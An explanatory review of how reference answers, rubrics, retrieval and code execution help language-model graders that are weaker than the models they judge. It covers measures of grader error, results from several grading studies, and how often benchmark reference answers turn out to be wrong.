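# Reference answers, rubrics and tools as aids for graders weaker than the model they grade

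## What does a grader need in order to judge an answer?

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language. A model that scores another model's answers is called a grader, or in some papers a judge, verifier or evaluator. People used to do most of this work, and researchers still usually measure graders against human verdicts, but human grading is slow and expensive. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a test of graders, lists the jobs that models have taken over: ranking models against each other, supplying the reward during training, and choosing the best of several candidate answers. If a grader rewards wrong answers during training, the trained model will tend to give more of them.

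In single grading, the simplest arrangement, the grader receives the task, one output and some instructions, and returns a verdict such as "correct" or a score from 1 to 10. In pairwise grading, it receives two outputs and picks the better one. Graders often favour whichever output comes first (or second), so researchers usually run each pair twice, once in each order. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), which tested graders mainly on business and finance questions, counted a pair as a tie if the two runs disagreed. Tan and colleagues counted such a pair as a wrong verdict, so a grader that tossed a coin on every run would score only 25%. Many researchers also let the grader write out its reasoning before the verdict, and some take a majority vote over several runs.

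The grader may be less able than the model it grades. One reason is cost. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 128 outputs for every question and had a model grade each one. On a test of 1,320 school mathematics problems, that comes to about 169,000 verdicts for one model and one grading method, which makes a small, fast grader attractive. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's lightweight models, as a grader that only had to compare outputs with known answers. The other reason is that the best model in existence has no better model to grade it, however much money a developer has. Tan and colleagues point out that people also find the outputs of stronger models harder to judge.

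A weak grader is one that cannot reliably produce a correct output itself on the task it grades. Weakness depends on the task, so the same model can be a strong grader of arithmetic and a weak grader of tax advice. It is a serious handicap in unaided grading, where the grader has only the task and the output. Krumdick and colleagues found high agreement with experts only on questions that the grader could answer itself.

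### The generation-verification gap

The case for using a weak grader is that recognising a correct answer is often easier than producing one. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap. Song and colleagues measured it by how much a model's outputs improve after a grader filters them.

Let f be the model that writes the outputs (the generator) and g the grader. J(f) is the average quality of f's outputs. If a right answer counts 1 and a wrong answer 0, J(f) is simply f's accuracy. The grader gives each output y to a question x a score, û_g(x, y), and a rule w converts the score into a weight. Multiplying the probability of each output by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to 1, gives a new distribution of outputs, f[w(û_g)]. The gap is the improvement:

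gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

In the simplest version, w is 1 for outputs that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest, which are discarded. Suppose a model writes 100 outputs to one question and 30 are right. If the grader keeps 50, of which 28 are right, accuracy rises from 30% to 56%, a gap of 26 percentage points. A gap of zero means that filtering didn't change accuracy, and a negative gap means that it lowered accuracy.

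Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. Here that is 26 out of 70, or 37%. The correction matters for strong generators. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle.

The formula for the gap includes both the generator and the grader, so the gap doesn't depend on the task alone. Song and colleagues found that it grew when they held the generator fixed and used larger graders, and shrank when they held the grader fixed and used larger generators, whose errors were harder to detect. Both trends make the gap smaller when a weak grader judges a strong generator. A weak grader costs less to run than a large one, but it did not reliably produce a positive gap in their experiments.

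Tasks still differ enormously in how much work it takes to check an answer, and factoring a large number is close to the ideal case. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number that a security company once published as a public challenge to find the two prime numbers whose product it is. Stephen Weis, who works at Anthropic, did so with the company's model Claude on September 19, 2026, and *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and both factors. For RSA-260, a somewhat smaller challenge number factored 16 days earlier, Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the search took about 4,900 days of graphics-chip time, worth some $414,000. Checking the factors of RSA-896 takes one multiplication, which a computer does in an instant. A reader can do a partial check by hand, since the factors end in 919 and 489, the product of those endings is 449,391, and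 RSA-896 ends in 391. Neither check requires any idea of how Weis and Claude found the factors.

An answer can be easy to check in theory and still be too hard for a particular grader to check. Song and colleagues tested four sizes of the Qwen-2 model on 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. Filling in a sudoku is hard in general, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits. Grading its own solutions raised the largest model's accuracy by 17 points, from about 9%, while the three smaller models gained essentially nothing. These models are from 2024, and current ones would surely do better at sudoku, but a check is still useful only to a grader that can carry it out.

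A long mathematical proof has no single check of this kind. Its last line is the statement the task asked for, so reading that line doesn't show whether the proof is correct, and one hidden flaw in an earlier step can invalidate it. The grader has to check every step, so small error rates add up. A grader that judges 99% of individual steps correctly, with its mistakes falling at random, would get through a sound 200-step proof without a false alarm only about 13% of the time. Making the grader more lenient would reduce false alarms but let more real flaws through.

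An answer can be too long for any person to check line by line. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had worked out with Claude. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich explains that the reader of an ordinary paper has to decide whether to believe every line. This proof has 17 million lines, and reading one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. It can be checked because it is written in Lean, a formal language in which a computer verifies each step.

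With an essay or a research plan, even the individual steps have no agreed standard of correctness. Davidson and colleagues separate factual and computational gaps from aesthetic ones, where objective measurement fails and people recognise quality they could neither explain nor reproduce. A research plan can be tested by carrying it out, but that may take months and a laboratory. Without a check, a grader may fall back on what is easy to see. Krumdick and colleagues list length, order and tone among the features that earlier studies found to sway graders. Tan and colleagues warn that human evaluators, too, may prefer the longer or more plausible answer to the correct one.

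### What each aid supplies

A reference answer, a rubric, a search engine or a tool that runs code can reduce the grader's work. A question that Krumdick and colleagues commissioned from finance professionals can serve as an example. Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on March 31, 2024 and $9,000 on March 31, 2025. How does the lease affect her 2023 accounts under IFRS 16, an international accounting standard?

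An unaided grader has to know that the standard allows a simplified treatment for assets of low value. It then has to spread the $21,000 evenly over two years, which gives $10,500 a year. Nine twelfths of that, for April to December, is $7,875. Abigail has paid only $3,000, so the remaining $4,875 is an accrued expense. A grader that makes a mistake at any step may reject a right answer, or accept a wrong one with the same mistake.

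A reference answer is an answer that the grader receives as correct, with or without its reasoning. The grader can then compare answers instead of solving the problem itself. With the experts' solution, it can look for $7,875 and $4,875 in the output without knowing any accounting. It must still find the final answer in a long text, decide whether a different wording or format means the same thing, and decide what to do about a correct figure that rests on bad reasoning. Simple string matching is often too crude for this. Tan and colleagues found that their automatic checker had marked some correct solutions wrong because of minor formatting differences, so they added a small language model to catch such cases. But language models also make comparison errors. Krumdick and colleagues saw graders mark outputs as matching the reference when they did not.

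A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, usually weighted, that the grader judges separately. For Abigail's lease, the criteria might be that the answer applies the simplified treatment, spreads the payments evenly, charges nine months to 2023 and records the unpaid part. Each criterion is narrower than the question of whether the whole answer is right. A rubric can also cover an essay or a research plan, for which no single reference answer exists. The grader still has to decide whether the output meets each criterion, and it may give full marks to an output with a fault that the rubric's author did not foresee.

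Retrieval means searching documents or the web and giving the grader what turns up. It supplies facts, where thinking harder helps a grader least. On a set of trivia questions, Song and colleagues measured gaps of less than one percentage point for Qwen-2 models of every size, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly. They had expected this because they thought a model either met the fact in training or did not. But Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, so there is a gap for facts at first, though it usually closes with more training. The two results are compatible because Song and colleagues had models grade their own answers, and a model is likely to find its own wrong answers believable, while Davidson and colleagues mainly tested answers supplied from outside.

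A grader's stored knowledge can also be out of date without the grader giving any sign of it. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed answer to a question, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one. A retrieved document can settle which answer is current, but the grader must still search for the right thing, judge whether the source is reliable, and work out whether the passage supports the claim. The text of IFRS 16 would help a good deal in Abigail's case, but the standard doesn't define "low value" numerically, so the grader would have to decide whether telephones qualify.

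Tool execution means running code, tests or a proof checker and passing the result to the grader. The grader can then see what a program does with a certain input instead of predicting it, and doesn't have to multiply two 135-digit numbers itself. Someone still has to choose what to run and interpret the result. For example, a calculator can confirm that nine twelfths of $10,500 is $7,875, but not that the accounting treatment behind the calculation is right.

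The aids also differ in how much preparation they need. For each task, a person or model that understands it has to write the reference answer or rubric. Krumdick and colleagues report that each of their questions, with its reference answer, took about an hour to create, clean and verify. A search engine or code interpreter needs no preparation for each question, but it leaves more of the reasoning to the grader.

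### Measuring a grader's errors

Researchers test whether an aid helps by comparing the grader's verdicts with those of human experts or with known answers. Suppose experts have labelled all 100 outputs in the earlier example, where the grader kept 50.

| | Experts: right | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 28 | 22 | 50 |
| Grader rejects | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

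The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, here 22 of 70, or 31%. The false negative rate is the share of right outputs that the grader rejects, here 2 of 30, or 7%.

Grader and experts agree on 28 + 48 = 76 outputs, so raw agreement is 76%. That sounds respectable until one notices that a grader which rejected everything would reach 70%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them says "right". The experts say "right" 30% of the time and the grader 50% of the time. By chance both would say "right" in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of cases and both "wrong" in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, which makes 50% in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that it could have been:

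kappa = (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The grader that rejects everything gets 0.

Kappa does not show whether a grader tends to accept wrong outputs or reject right ones. Suppose a stricter grader accepts only 15 of the 30 right outputs and 3 of the 70 wrong ones. Its kappa is also 0.52, but its false positive rate is 4% and its false negative rate is 50%. This difference matters a lot to someone who wants to train a model on the accepted outputs, because 83% of the outputs the strict grader accepts are right, compared with 56% for the lenient grader.

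Kappa also depends on the share of outputs that are right. If only 5 in 100 were right, as may happen on very hard tasks, the lenient grader with the same two error rates would have a kappa of about 0.16, and roughly six in seven of the outputs it accepted would be wrong. Kappas from different test sets are therefore hard to compare, so it is better to have the two error rates as well.

All of these measures treat the experts' labels as the truth, but experts disagree too. Krumdick and colleagues collected three labels for each of 1,200 outputs, and all three annotators agreed on a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" for only 54% of them. The researchers excluded the 14% for which the annotators reached no consensus or agreed only that they were not sure, so the reported kappas cover only cases that experts could decide.

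## How much does a correct reference answer help?

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed reference-guided grading in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* after they noticed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, accepted wrong answers to elementary mathematics problems that it could solve when given only the problem. They tested it on ten mathematics questions, showing it two outputs in both orders. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials with an ordinary prompt, in 6 when it reasoned step by step first, and in 3 when it had a reference answer.

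Twenty trials are too few to estimate the size of the effect. GPT-4 itself also wrote the reference answers, some of which were wrong. Later researchers used many more questions, references that people had checked, and graders of very different strength.

### Questions that the grader can and cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the questions a grader can answer from those it can't. Six models each answered 200 questions, and annotators labelled the 1,200 outputs. Financial analysts wrote 160 of the questions, as 80 conversations of two questions each (the question about Abigail's lease is the second in one of them). The other 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, with reference answers that the researchers had corrected by hand. The annotators marked an output wrong if any part of it was wrong. Removing the undecided cases left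 1,036 outputs for single grading. Pairwise grading used 604 pairs, each with one right and one wrong output.

Five of the six models also served as graders. The smallest, Gemma 2 2B, did not, because it too often failed to give its verdict in the required format. The five were weak graders on much of the test. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, and the other four answered between 36% and 52% correctly.

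Each grader judged outputs with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. When there was a reference, the prompt described it as always correct and instructed the grader to first compare the output with it. Each verdict was the majority vote of five runs. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the grader and the annotators, split by whether the grader had answered the question correctly itself.

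| Grader | Grader's own answer | Pairwise, no reference | Pairwise, own reference | Pairwise, human reference | Single, no reference | Single, own reference | Single, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
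| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

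GPT-4o's pairwise kappa on questions it had missed was 0.30 without a reference and 0.83 with a human one. Using its own wrong answer as the reference lowered kappa to 0.16. Across the five graders, a human reference raised pairwise kappa by an average of about 0.55 on questions the grader had missed and about 0.22 on questions it had answered correctly.

The gain is smaller on questions that the grader could answer, but it still needs an explanation, since a grader that can solve a problem shouldn't need the solution. GPT-4's behaviour in 2023 suggests that a grader may repeat the mistake in a flawed solution if it reads that solution before working out its own. A correct answer in the prompt protects against this. In pairwise grading, the graders' own correct answers also helped all five of them, which fits this explanation.

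Comparisons within a row of the table are safer than comparisons between rows. In single grading with a human reference, GPT-4o's kappa is higher on questions it missed (0.81) than on questions it answered correctly (0.59), probably because the share of correct outputs, which affects kappa, differs between the two groups. Some groups are also small, and the margin of error on the 0.81 is 0.13.

A small grader with a human reference did better than a large grader without one. Over all questions in single grading, Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.24 unaided and 0.63 with the human reference, while GPT-4o had 0.47 unaided. Rewording the prompt did not change the 0.63 or the 0.47. The advantage was much smaller in pairwise grading, where the overall results are F1 scores. F1 combines the share of accepted outputs that are right with the share of right outputs that the grader accepts. Qwen scored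 0.85 with a reference and GPT-4o scored 0.82 without one, a difference within the margin of error.

The choice of grader still mattered when every grader had a reference. In single grading, kappas ranged from 0.63 for Qwen and Yi to 0.78 for Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4o at 0.68. Krumdick and colleagues also scored outputs by how many words and phrases they shared with the same references, but the best such formula reached a pairwise kappa of only 0.28. Even the weakest of the five language models did better than that with a human reference, so much of the benefit comes from the grader's ability to read and compare the two texts.

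Human references reduced false positives, false negatives and graders' tendency to be more lenient towards their own outputs. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) likewise found no significant sign of this bias when graders had references for free-form questions. Their graders also accurately judged answers to questions that they had first answered wrongly.

The finance experiment may exaggerate the benefit, because the annotators used the same human-written reference as the aided grader and were told to treat it as correct even if they found an error in it. Both could therefore mark an output wrong when it reached a defensible answer by another route, and this would count as agreement. The effect is probably small here, because the analysts wrote the questions to have one unambiguous answer and then checked the references. It could be larger with looser questions.

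### References that a model writes and a person checks

Because an hour of expert time per question is expensive, Krumdick and colleagues also tried references that GPT-4o had written and experts had judged correct. They could do this only for the questions GPT-4o had got right. On those questions, the average kappas over the five graders were as follows.

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
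| Written by GPT-4o, verified by people | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Taken at random from another question | 0.50 |

The verified machine references came close to the human ones because the grader mainly needs correct content to compare against, and who wrote it matters much less. Random references, which had the style and length of real ones but were about a different question, barely helped. Deliberately wrong references made grading worse than having no reference. The remaining difference of 0.08 between human and verified machine references is about the size of the margins of error, and part of it may also come from the annotators' use of the human references.

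Checking an answer should usually take less time than writing one, but it still requires an expert. GPT-4o missed 32% of the finance questions, and for those someone would have had to write a reference or correct GPT-4o's attempt. Someone would also have had to identify those questions, which a weak grader can't do reliably. Krumdick and colleagues also warn that a model's own references, even verified ones, may strengthen its preference for its own outputs.

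All of these models date from 2024. Current models would miss far fewer of the questions, so a reference would help them less on this test. The same pattern would probably hold on questions that current graders do miss, but that is an extrapolation, and the size of the gain could be quite different.

### Short answers to reasoning questions

A larger test confirms the benefit on problems with short, definite answers. Developers often train reasoning models on such problems, rewarding outputs that match the reference. For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected problems in mathematics, logic and general reasoning from 41 sources. They left out proofs and open-ended questions, so the answers were numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple-choice selections or short pieces of text. Then 22 models answered the problems, and at least two people labelled each output considered for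 the test. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong output, so random guessing would score 50%.

Yan and colleagues ran twelve graders with and without the reference answer. The table shows nine of them. The numbers in the models' names give their size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. (For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the first number is the total.)

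| Grader | Accuracy without reference (%) | Accuracy with reference (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 80.15 | 93.80 | +13.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.90 | 95.80 | +16.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.75 | 94.00 | +18.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.40 | 92.00 | +17.60 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.10 | 81.10 | +19.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.00 | 83.25 | +8.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.10 | 73.05 | +8.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.35 | 60.95 | +5.60 |
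| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.50 | 44.15 | −0.35 |

With a reference, Qwen3-8B misgraded 6% of the outputs, compared with 24% without one. As on the finance questions, adding a reference helped more than using a much larger grader. Qwen3-4B scored 92% with references, while the 235-billion-parameter model scored 80% without them.

The Llama results show that weaker graders don't always gain more. The one-billion-parameter model scored below chance in both conditions, so it apparently couldn't do the comparison at all. Size alone doesn't predict how well a grader will use a reference, since Llama 3.3 70B gained only half as much as the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B, which rose from 77% to 92%.

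For comparison, the researchers ran *Math-verify*, a widely used program that applies fixed matching rules. It got 86% of the verdicts right when the answer was a number, but only 55% for multiple choice and 52% for short text. Language models did much better overall, but they made some of the same kinds of mistake. They often rejected correct values listed in a different order from the reference, and they also rejected algebraic expressions that were equivalent to the reference but not simplified. GPT-4o was 95% accurate on numerical answers in general, 87% when the answer contained several values, and 78% on equations.

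Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 outputs on which five good graders had split three to two. People labelled 709 of these outputs as wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6% with references. The best graders, one of them trained for this kind of checking, reached 87.9%. The sample is deliberately unfavourable, especially to the five graders used to select it, but the results show that a grader may need a good deal of judgment even with a correct reference.

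Those remaining errors matter in training. Yan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems several times, using a different grader to supply the reward each time. Graders that had done well on *VerifyBench*, such as Qwen3-4B, clearly improved the model's results on other mathematics tests. Weak graders sometimes made the model worse, even though they too could compare its answers with references.

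### Unaided graders are too generous

References correct over-scoring more than under-scoring, because unaided graders tend to give outputs higher scores than they deserve. Graders show the same tendency when they rate on a scale without a reference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) covers 12 graders and 5,000 prompts with their responses. Scores bunched near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most responses looking strong in isolation. Scores also changed from run to run. Without a reference to compare against, a grader can more easily miss a wrong figure in a fluent answer.

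In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (July 2026), Kranti and Vajjala found that LLM graders gave too much credit in three languages. They first tested how much each grader knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference answer and where it appeared. Adding the reference flipped up to 85% of the "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts in some settings.

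The 85% is the largest effect, so it is weak evidence of the typical one. When Kranti and Vajjala compared a subset of the verdicts with human labels, the changes generally agreed with the labels, which suggests that the references made the verdicts more accurate. They recommend grading a sample with references before relying on a grader without them. A developer who can't provide a reference for every question could use such a sample to estimate how much the grader inflates scores. This wouldn't correct individual verdicts on the remaining questions, but it would show whether the unaided scores are usable.

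### Tasks with no single right answer

A reference for an essay, a summary or a piece of advice is only one of many good outputs, so a mismatch with it is weak evidence of an error. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a reference helped on questions with a single answer but not on news summaries.

The wording of the prompt can make a reference more useful on open-ended tasks. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested two prompts for pairwise grading:

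- *RefEval* presents the reference as a successful and factually correct response to the instruction. The grader has to decide which output follows the instruction better. It checks facts, especially numbers, against the reference, considers why the reference succeeds, and compares how closely each output matches it. Extra material that goes beyond the reference counts against an output.
- *RefMatch* turns the task into matching. The grader has to decide which output is more similar to the reference in meaning and style.

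*RefEval* therefore leaves the grader more room to prefer a good output that differs from the reference.

Shi and colleagues tried the prompts on five collections of output pairs in which people had chosen the better output. The tasks included general instructions, conversations and summaries, and one collection contained pairs designed to mislead graders. Eleven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters graded the pairs, and GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of them, wrote the references. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the grader agreed with people, averaged over both orders of the outputs, so chance is 50%.

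Average accuracy was 79.1% with *RefEval* and 77.7% with *RefMatch*. The researchers' own prompt without a reference reached 73.7%, 5.4 points below *RefEval*. Two older prompts that included the reference but gave little guidance on how to use it reached 74.0% and 74.8%, only about 2 points above their versions without a reference. *RefEval* also raised the average agreement between pairs of graders from 76.6% to 81.4%.

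The weaker graders generally gained more, although a better prompt accounts for part of their improvement. Llama 3 8B rose 17.4 points, from 60.1% with an older prompt to 77.5% with *RefEval*. But it reached 72.3% with the new prompt without a reference, so the reference and its instructions added about 5 points. Mistral 7B gained 8 points on the same comparison. Llama 3.1 70B, already at 85.6%, gained only 0.3, and Qwen 2.5 14B lost about one point.

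Shi and colleagues had people edit some of GPT-4o's references for the misleading pairs to near-perfect quality. As a grader, GPT-4o was 85.4% accurate on these pairs with no reference, 86.8% with its unedited references and 88.4% with the edited ones. Qwen 2.5 72B, a weaker grader, scored 71.0%, 79.9% and 81.8% under the same conditions. Most of Qwen's improvement came from the unedited references, while editing accounted for about half of GPT-4o's.

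References from less capable models could help too. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 80.3% to 85.0% with references from a 12B model, and to 83.4% with references from a 7B model. These smaller models presumably didn't supply much knowledge that the grader lacked. A plausible explanation is that even an ordinary attempt at the task helps the grader focus on the instruction's requirements, which is useful when one output is attractive but doesn't meet them.

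Using several references gave at most a slight gain on tasks with many good answers. When graders judged each pair repeatedly, with a reference from a different model each time, and took the majority vote, accuracy on four of the collections rose from 78.2% to 78.9%. Putting three references into one prompt gave 76.2% at best, lower than with a single reference.

Reference answers also helped when the eleven models scored outputs one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs. The researchers used the scores to infer which output was better, and a *RefEval* prompt raised accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. For the stronger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, average accuracy rose from 80.0% to 81.7%.

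### Training on the aided verdicts

Shi and colleagues then tested whether training on more accurate verdicts produces a better model. They started with 60,000 instructions and reference responses from DeepSeek-V3, a strong model. Generating the references cost about $40. They trained two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to imitate the references, then trained them further on their own verdicts.

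In the second stage, each model wrote five outputs per instruction and compared all ten pairs, which came to 600,000 verdicts. The best and worst outputs for each instruction formed one training example. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, then made the model more likely to produce the better output and less likely to produce the worse one. The researchers ran this stage with unaided verdicts, with *RefEval* verdicts, and with scores from ArmoRM, a separate model already trained to predict human preferences.

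AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are two tests in which a strong model compares outputs with GPT-4's. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation of references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then unaided verdicts | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
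| Imitation, then *RefEval* verdicts | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Imitation, then ArmoRM scores | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Imitation alone accounts for more than half of the total improvement in three of the four columns and almost half in the other. Having references during grading adds a further 2.3 to 5.6 points, the difference between unaided and *RefEval* verdicts. That was enough to match or beat ArmoRM in most cases, without the preference labels needed to train such a model.

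*RefEval* still beat unaided verdicts for Llama when the references came from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The two tests measure similar abilities, so such a large difference makes it hard to summarize the benefit in one number. Both also use language models as graders, so part of the gain could reflect a style that those graders score highly.

With a reference answer, both models' verdicts improved substantially on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, Llama's also improved considerably, but Qwen's improved less. Shi and colleagues suggest that references are harder to use well in open-ended work, and that Qwen was less prepared to do so because it had received less post-training.

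## What happens when the reference is wrong or not the only right answer?

A reference improves grading only if it is correct, the grader follows it, and other correct answers still get credit, but any of these conditions can fail.

### Wrong references

Krumdick and colleagues also gave their graders deliberately wrong references. They edited each human-written reference to reach a different final answer in the same style. For Abigail's lease, such an edit might charge twelve months of rent to 2023 instead of nine, which gives an expense of $10,500 instead of $7,875. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, wrong references lowered the five graders' average kappa from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21.

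The random references did no such damage, probably because a grader can easily see that a text about bond prices has nothing to do with a lease. A solution that applies the right standard to the right figures and makes one mistake is much harder to dismiss.

A grader that followed a wrong reference exactly would reject almost every output, because right outputs contradict the reference and wrong ones rarely contain the reference's mistake. Its kappa would therefore be about 0. The graders came fairly close to this, rejecting many right outputs and accepting few wrong ones. When they did accept an output, it was usually because they had compared it wrongly with the reference. In some cases, though, a grader noticed the mistake in the reference and graded the output correctly.

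The harm from a wrong reference depended on whether the grader could answer the question itself. On questions it could answer, a wrong reference cut kappa from 0.56 to 0.22. On questions it couldn't, the grader had little accuracy to lose, and kappa was 0.22 without a reference and 0.24 with a wrong one.

### How often are references wrong?

Unchecked references can be unreliable. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of GPT-4's 40 references for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench were either wrong or reached a correct final answer through invalid reasoning.

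Experts make mistakes too, especially on very hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists in over a hundred subjects. A language model grades outputs by comparing them with the specialists' answers. Reviewers with graduate degrees looked at each question, but the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Experts later audited two samples of 300 questions, with faulty questions corrected or removed between the rounds. The organisers estimated that experts would still dispute 15.4% of the public set.

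The selection method probably raised the share of wrong references. It kept a question only if leading models failed to give the reference answer, so a correct answer counted as a failure when the reference was wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong references, and models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of wrong references rises from 5% to about 21%.

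A later audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found more problems after experts and models checked all 2,500 HLE questions. It passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and classed 689 as uncertain because it could not establish whether they were valid. Some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, so fewer than 1,143 corrected a wrong reference.

Zhai and colleagues corrected the problem or the answer in some text questions, and GPT-5.2's accuracy on those questions rose from 14% to 52%. The other models they report gained 30 to 40 points. On all text questions, GPT-5.2 rose from 33% to 43%. If the corrected questions account for that whole increase, they make up about a quarter of the text questions. The models' ranking on the full exam stayed the same, but on the corrected questions alone GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

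Part of these gains may come from the revision method. Zhai and colleagues used models' repeated attempts to find suspicious questions and to draft some repairs, so the revisions may favour answers that models tend to give. But experts made the final decisions, and they were not supposed to treat agreement among models as proof.

Epoch AI, a research institute, found a similar problem in FrontierMath, its test of several hundred mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Models submit their answers as short programs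 that return a definite value, which makes them easy to compare with the reference answer, but a correct answer is still marked wrong if the reference is wrong.

*From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 checked the reference answers to 612 medical multiple-choice questions that twelve models had answered. Most were questions on which the four leading models disagreed or which all twelve had missed. The auditor chose its own answer before rating the reference, and a second reviewer then tried to defend the reference. The auditor flagged 136 questions, and 125 of those flags survived the second review, some of them for an ambiguous question or an outdated answer. That is 20% of a sample chosen largely for its difficulty, so the rate for medical questions in general is probably much lower.

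The same audit suggests an easy way to find suspect references. On 94 of the questions that every model had missed, at least eight models agreed on an answer other than the reference, and the audit kept its flag on 59 of these. A reference is therefore worth rechecking when models agree on a different answer, though the models may share a mistake, and the audit itself relied on models. Removing all 125 flagged questions raised each model's score by two to three points and hardly changed the models' ranking. Wrong references can still matter a great deal in training, where they reward wrong answers, even when they have little effect on rankings.

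Computing reference answers with a program avoids clerical errors but can repeat one mistake many times. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines a set of 300 tax questions whose instructions say that one line of the form can't fall below zero. The program that produced the answers left out this rule, and adding it changed 27 of the 300 references. A model trained on the faulty references could learn to ignore the rule, because the error is always the same.

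Some of these mistakes are avoidable. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics test whose contributors had to write out full solutions, although these weren't used in grading. In several cases this exposed a mistake and led to a corrected answer. Contributors then read each other's questions, a language model reviewed every submission, and the authors rechecked any question that no model had solved. The last check is particularly useful because unsolved questions are more likely to have wrong references.

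### Graders that ignore the reference

A correct reference doesn't help if the grader relies on its own knowledge instead. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens by replacing correct references with wrong ones and checking whether graders followed the wrong ones.

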